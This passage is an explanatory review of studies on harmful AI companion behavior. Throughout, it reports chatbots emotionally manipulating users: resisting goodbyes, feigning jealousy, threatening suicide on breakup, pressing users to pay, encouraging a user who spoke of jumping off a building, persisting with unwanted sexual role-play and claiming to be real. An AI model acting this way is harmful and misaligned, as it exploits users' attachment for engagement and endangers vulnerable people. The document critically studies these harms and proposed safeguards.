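Some examples are rather mild for such serious labels. When one user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. The researchers counted this as control, though between two people it could easily be flirting. In an example of manipulation, a user who had run out of the app's virtual coins told Replika that they couldn't afford a necklace for it. Replika asked for the necklace anyway, and the user promised to try. Because the company sells the coins, this request is less harmless than it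 looks.

The counts are probably somewhat high. The researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand and found harmful behavior in 454, or 22.7%. The rate for the whole set was 29.3%, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap if the sample was random. GPT-4o seems to have labeled excerpts as harmful more readily than the human coders did. Its agreement with them was acceptable but not excellent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

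Many of the excerpts also come from early, fairly weak chatbots. When a user said their daughter had been bullied, Replika remarked that it was Monday. That counts as disregard, and it angered the user, but the program had probably lost track of the conversation. Users also invited some of the antisocial behavior. In a popular challenge on the forum, they handed Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do.

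### Four roles in causing harm

Zhang and colleagues also asked what part the chatbot played in each kind of harm. They distinguished four roles, according to who started the harmful behavior and whether the chatbot took part in it directly:

| | The chatbot takes part directly | The chatbot encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot starts it** | Perpetrator | Instigator |
| **The user starts it** | Facilitator | Enabler |

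Replika acted as a perpetrator when it told a user, without provocation, that they were a failure. It acted as an instigator when it brought beer and cocaine into a role-play scene, and as a facilitator when it accepted a joint from a user and passed more back. It acted as an enabler when it replied enthusiastically to a user who spoke of jumping off a tall building.

The researchers did not publish counts for the roles, so we can't tell from their data who usually started it either. But the scheme shows a gap in Chu and colleagues' percentages for playing along, which cover only replies to users' harmful messages. Those percentages concern facilitators and enablers, and leave out cases where a companion bullies a polite user.

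This matters because different people could be harmed. When a user swears at a chatbot, the usual worry is that the user will treat people the same way, which neither study tested. When a chatbot encourages a suicidal user or keeps making sexual advances after a refusal, it may harm the user directly. The June version of "Illusions of Intimacy" calls all of these "toxic relationships", which makes it hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot is behaving badly.

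### Harms that users describe

Counting bad messages doesn't show how much they hurt users. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analyzed Replika users' own complaints in 111 posts from r/replika and 4,401 comments on them. The posts are from 2023 and 2024, starting roughly where Zhang and colleagues' data end.

Some complaints match the earlier categories. One user described a Replika that declared its love and then immediately began talking about divorce, which left the user shaken. Another asked for rough treatment in an erotic role-play, but the chatbot kept choking them well past what they wanted. Users traded advice on regaining control, such as typing "STOP" or downvoting a reply.

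A large share of the distress came instead from changes to the app. After updates, some Replikas forgot names, turned cold or ended the relationship. Users call the result "Post Update Blues". Several complained of gaslighting, but some of them were accusing Luka, the company that makes Replika, and not the chatbot. Much of the anger was caused by the filters that Luka put on erotic role-play in February 2023, which were meant to prevent a different harm.

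Henriksen and colleagues did not estimate how common this behavior is, and people with a grievance have more reason to post. Surveys avoid that problem, and in one published in 2025, about a third of teenagers who used AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Their discomfort could have come from anything between an odd remark and a threat.

### Evidence from 2026

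*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives the clearest recent accounts of controlling companions. The researchers interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats.

One woman had a Character.AI companion that called her an idiot and told her to change her dress before a party because it would attract attention. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships. Another Character.AI user had a companion that began acting jealous of her real boyfriend. She started calling him her best friend to placate it. When she went to visit him, it sent notifications to her phone asking why she wasn't with it. A third woman, who used the Chinese app Maoxiang, had to swear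 repeatedly that she loved her companion, and complained that it turned every topic into something sexual.

The second and third relationships were still going on at the time of the study, so this behavior did not disappear with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. The first case is harder to interpret because another user had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness, and the woman hadn't read the book. The model may have been faithfully playing a possessive man, though the effect on her was much the same.

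Sixteen volunteers are too few to show how common such companions are, especially as Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had written online about their relationships. *When Chatbots Accommodate* compared chatbots but didn't test whether they turn jealous or coercive.

In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) collected a larger dataset for a different purpose. It contains 43,851 snippets of Replika conversations that users posted between January 2021 and January 2026. The researchers labeled 2,123 of them with eight of Zhang and colleagues' categories or as harmless, to test how well 20 language models could assign the same labels.

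About 48% of the labeled conversations were sexual, while manipulation and self-harm were comparatively rare. These rates don't apply to Replika in general, because the researchers used six language models to pick out suspicious conversations and kept mainly those that at least four had flagged. Their labels also don't distinguish cases in which the chatbot starts the harm from cases in which it follows the user's lead.

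The best model, GPT-4o, matched the final labels about 86% of the time. That figure may somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the human annotator revised the labels after seeing the models' combined labels. Even so, most models had trouble identifying manipulation, and they often labeled harmless conversations as harmful. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, so their count of 365 manipulative exchanges is probably among the least reliable in their table.

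## What the findings imply for companion design

The conversations show two problems that need different fixes. Some companions go along with a user who turns abusive or suicidal, and these need to set boundaries or calm the exchange down. Others pressure the user, and designers need to remove whatever makes them clingy. Chu and colleagues aimed their recommendations mostly at compliant companions, but the best evidence on what to change concerns the clingy ones.

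### The recommendations

In the June version of "Illusions of Intimacy", Chu and colleagues ask companies to add pauses, reminders that the companion is artificial, and software that moderates messages in real time. In the November version, they also ask developers to train companions with reward models that put users' long-term wellbeing and human relationships above engagement, and they call for independent audits of the finished products.

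Both versions recommend that regulators treat emotionally adaptive chatbots as high-risk systems, subject to oversight and impact assessments. Both also call for teaching digital literacy, so that young people in particular understand the limits of a chatbot's empathy. The authors tested none of these measures.

### Changing what training rewards

A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's replies during training. Developers usually build one by showing people two replies to the same message and asking which they prefer. The reward model learns a score *r* for each reply, so that the difference between two scores predicts people's choices:

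*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Suppose a user writes that they are skipping dinner with friends to stay in and chat. The companion could say it is delighted (reply A) or tell them to go and report back tomorrow (reply B). If 73% of raters prefer A, A's score will be about 1 point higher than B's.

Developers then tune the chatbot to score highly, with a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. Perfect tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β). With a β of 0.5, a chatbot that used to give the two replies equally often would now give A 88% of the time. Tuning has turned a moderate preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot, although nobody intended to build a companion that keeps people from their friends.

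Such ratings may be misleading because they are made too early, when raters have seen roughly what participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues saw in their first conversation. In that trial, the warm models' appeal faded over time, while participants slowly came to like the cold models more. They found both kinds equally helpful throughout.

Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their test model at a steering strength of 0.28, below the 0.5 at which attachment peaked. Training on first impressions could explain the trend, but companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

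Training companions for wellbeing instead of approval is hard because developers would have to measure wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of warmth on emotional health at 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. They found no significant effect on social health or relationships. If the average effects are this close to zero, wellbeing surveys would give a reward model very little to learn from. Developers would also have to work out which of a month's replies had helped or harmed wellbeing.

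Designers could use a substitute measure, such as separation distress, which the warm models increased. But a chatbot tuned hard to reduce it might become unpleasant. At the coldest setting in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of the people who chose to say goodbye to their AI felt worse afterward, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

The trial better supports turning the warmth down somewhat, which reduced attachment without measurably reducing helpfulness or wellbeing. However, the participants were a cross-section of UK adults, and people who pay for a companion because it is warm may react differently. The topic of conversation also mattered. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics (0.06 standard deviations).

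### Companions that resist a goodbye

Pressure on users is easier to identify when they try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps with 200 conversations per app. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative.

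The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellness app. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it would lower the average to 31%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but the researchers scripted them.

The most common tactic was to suggest, in tones from mild to cloying, that the user was leaving too soon. Others were more forceful, such as claiming to exist only for the user or role-playing grabbing the user's arm. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and users write many of the characters on such apps. Some of the clinginess may therefore come from a character's description rather than the company's design. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it arises from training, developers' instructions or by accident.

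One experiment tested whether these replies work. In it, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each then sent a farewell and received one of six replies, after which they could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to quit such an app.

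| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterward | Average messages sent afterward | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too early | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

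The claim that manipulation raised engagement "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages. The ratio is so large mainly because people who got the neutral farewell sent almost none. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds. The comparison also favors the manipulative replies, since a polite goodbye gives people nothing to answer. An ordinary friendly question would have made a fairer control.

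Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain why people answered the others. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. One responded to the arm-grabbing companion by offering to talk again after eight that evening.

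The last column of the table matters most for design. Users would punish a company for the crude tactics, but the reply that kept them chatting longest made them no more likely to quit than a neutral one. Complaints and cancellations therefore won't make companies drop it. Another experiment found that this reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't require much of a relationship with the companion.

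### Pressure in longer relationships

Chen and Hiniker studied people who had dated a chatbot, unlike De Freitas and colleagues, whose participants had no prior relationship with the chatbot. They collected some of their data through a diary with 13 prompts, which asked for screenshots of moments such as a bedtime conversation. They found subtler forms of pressure as well as the companion that demanded oaths of love and the one that threatened suicide.

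A man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It said this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he reassured it. A woman who planned to delete Replika after an exam had second thoughts because of how it said goodbye. Another woman's companion on the app BIMOBIMO would block her during arguments. She used up her free messages winning it back and then had to pay for more.

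Chen and Hiniker call such behavior "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. The BIMOBIMO case fits this definition well because the quarrel led to a payment. In other cases the benefit to the company is less direct. We also can't tell from chat excerpts what the company's designers intended, and the companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had created.

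People were also able to leave these companions. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which appears to cover the same 16 people, describes a woman who deleted her app about two months after she turned to it over a breakup, and a man who lost interest after his exams ended. Thirteen of the 16 had conflicts with their companions, sometimes because the companion misunderstood them or lost track of the conversation.

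Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a breakup gracefully, match the user's level of intimacy without trying to raise it, and stop ending every message with a question. The rule about goodbyes would be the easiest to adopt. De Freitas and colleagues detected farewells with a list of 60 expressions, and a company could require a plain reply whenever one appears, without needing a theory of wellbeing. The rule would miss a lot, though, because only 12% to 23% of the conversations in the researchers' three sets of chat logs contained a farewell, and jealousy can come up at any time.

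The same study also supports the independent audits that Chu and colleagues propose, because three researchers with ordinary access to the apps found large differences between competing products. But they used new accounts or fresh conversations, so an audit of this kind would miss a companion that becomes possessive after six months.

In *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, Lindahl (2026) describes work at Carnegie Mellon University that might fill this gap. The team is examining court documents from cases of alleged harm to learn how relationships with chatbots go wrong. It is also exploring simulated users who talk to a chatbot over time, so that developers could test a product before release. The project is at an early stage, and the November 2026 announcement gives no results. Both methods have weaknesses, since lawsuits over-represent severe harm and a simulated user may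 not become attached the way a lonely person does.

### Boundaries for companions that play along

Designers of compliant companions have to decide when the companion should stop going along with a user, which is difficult because many people deliberately choose dark or erotic fiction. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study preferred Kindroid because it would make explicit images that Replika and Nomi would not. A filter that blocks every violent or sexual message would take away what such users want, and there is little evidence that it would protect anyone.

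A companion has much stronger reason to break character when a user mentions suicide or asks it to stop something. Missing a warning could lead to a death, which is far worse than briefly annoying a user with an unnecessary interruption. A sensible boundary would therefore depend more on who could get hurt than on how shocking the words are.

Moderation software would have to make that distinction, and recent evidence on whether it can is mixed. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined chats donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika for 14 signs of emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the AI's judgment or using it in place of other people. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of 114 conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations. Language models that anyone can download recognized 12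 of the 14 signs satisfactorily in at least one setup.

The researchers first removed 41 transcripts of pure role-play by hand. A live system would have to do this automatically. It would also process far more harmless messages than the tests contained, so false alarms would be a bigger problem. Suppose 1% of conversations are worrying, and a detector catches 80% of those but flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, it would raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

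Nguyen and colleagues want the response to match the evidence. If someone keeps asking the companion to make their decisions, it could ask what they think before giving advice. If someone starts to treat it as their only support, it could bring up other people. The researchers argue that automated detection alone should never justify drastic steps, such as cutting off access. They haven't tested these responses on users. They also point out that the monitoring could become surveillance, since it means analyzing people's most intimate conversations and could leave companies with profiles of their users' weaknesses.

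### Reminders and pauses

Reminders that a companion isn't human are easy to add, but they may be harmful, according to a February 2026 opinion paper by the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo. As UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* explains, users already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who could judge them or gossip, so a reminder might encourage them to disclose more. It could also make an isolated user feel more alone. The researchers' gravest concern is that a reminder might make a suicidal user want to leave this reality to join the companion.

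These arguments come from related research, not from a trial of reminders. Good evidence supports the claim that people can become attached to a companion even when they know it is artificial. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, and that he still felt she existed. The claim that reminders cause harm is more speculative, and any harm probably depends on timing, since a notice at the start of a chat is very different from one that interrupts a confession of despair.

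Some companions also contradict such notices. One told a user that its existence was "simply the truth", and another claimed to have eaten at a restaurant near where the user was traveling. It would make sense to stop companions from presenting such claims as fact before adding more reminders, though the claims may be part of the story in an agreed role-play.

There is even less evidence that pauses help. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment grew with only five to ten minutes of conversation each weekday, so a break after several hours would not have affected those participants. Such a break might help people who chat through the night, but that is a different problem from attachment.

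### What users could lose

Any of these changes would affect people who value their companions as they are. In a survey that Chu and colleagues cite, 3% of Replika users credited it with relieving suicidal thoughts. An autistic man in Chen and Hiniker's study said his companion told him stories about having a family that also didn't understand autism. He said the stories helped his mental health and were worth the $40 he paid. The month-long trials found no average benefit of this kind, but a few people could still have benefited a great deal. The users' accounts don't show how these people would have fared without a chatbot.

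Companies can also do harm by changing a companion suddenly. After Replika removed erotic role-play, moderators pinned suicide hotlines to its Reddit forum, as Pang and colleagues recount, and users described grief like that of losing a human partner. Nguyen and colleagues mention similar reactions, including anxiety and trouble sleeping, after another app, Soulmate, closed.

These episodes are at least as good an argument for introducing restrictions before people become attached as they are against restrictions, which is how they are sometimes used. A company could apply new limits to new accounts first, and give existing users notice and time to adjust. Pang and colleagues make continuity one of their design principles for the same reason. Continuity can't be absolute, because a companion that encourages suicide needs fixing at once, even if users are attached to it.

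### Laws and company measures

Reminders have the weakest evidence of the measures but have made the most progress in law. New York and California both require them, as UW-Milwaukee notes. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice whenever a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires services to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is artificial and that they should take a break.

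Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which addresses the most dangerous failure in the screenshots. Neither law, as passed, requires companies to train their companions for users' long-term wellbeing, submit to independent audits or let users say goodbye without pressure. New York enacted its law in May 2025, before the June version of "Illusions of Intimacy" appeared, so the paper did not cause it.

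Character.AI has gone further than either law for minors. In November 2025 it ended open-ended chats for users under 18, after limiting their daily time. If its age checks work, that removes the risk of a clinging or compliant companion for them on its service, but teenagers can move to other apps. The experiments on warmth and goodbyes involved only adults, so they can't show whether teenagers are better off without these chats.
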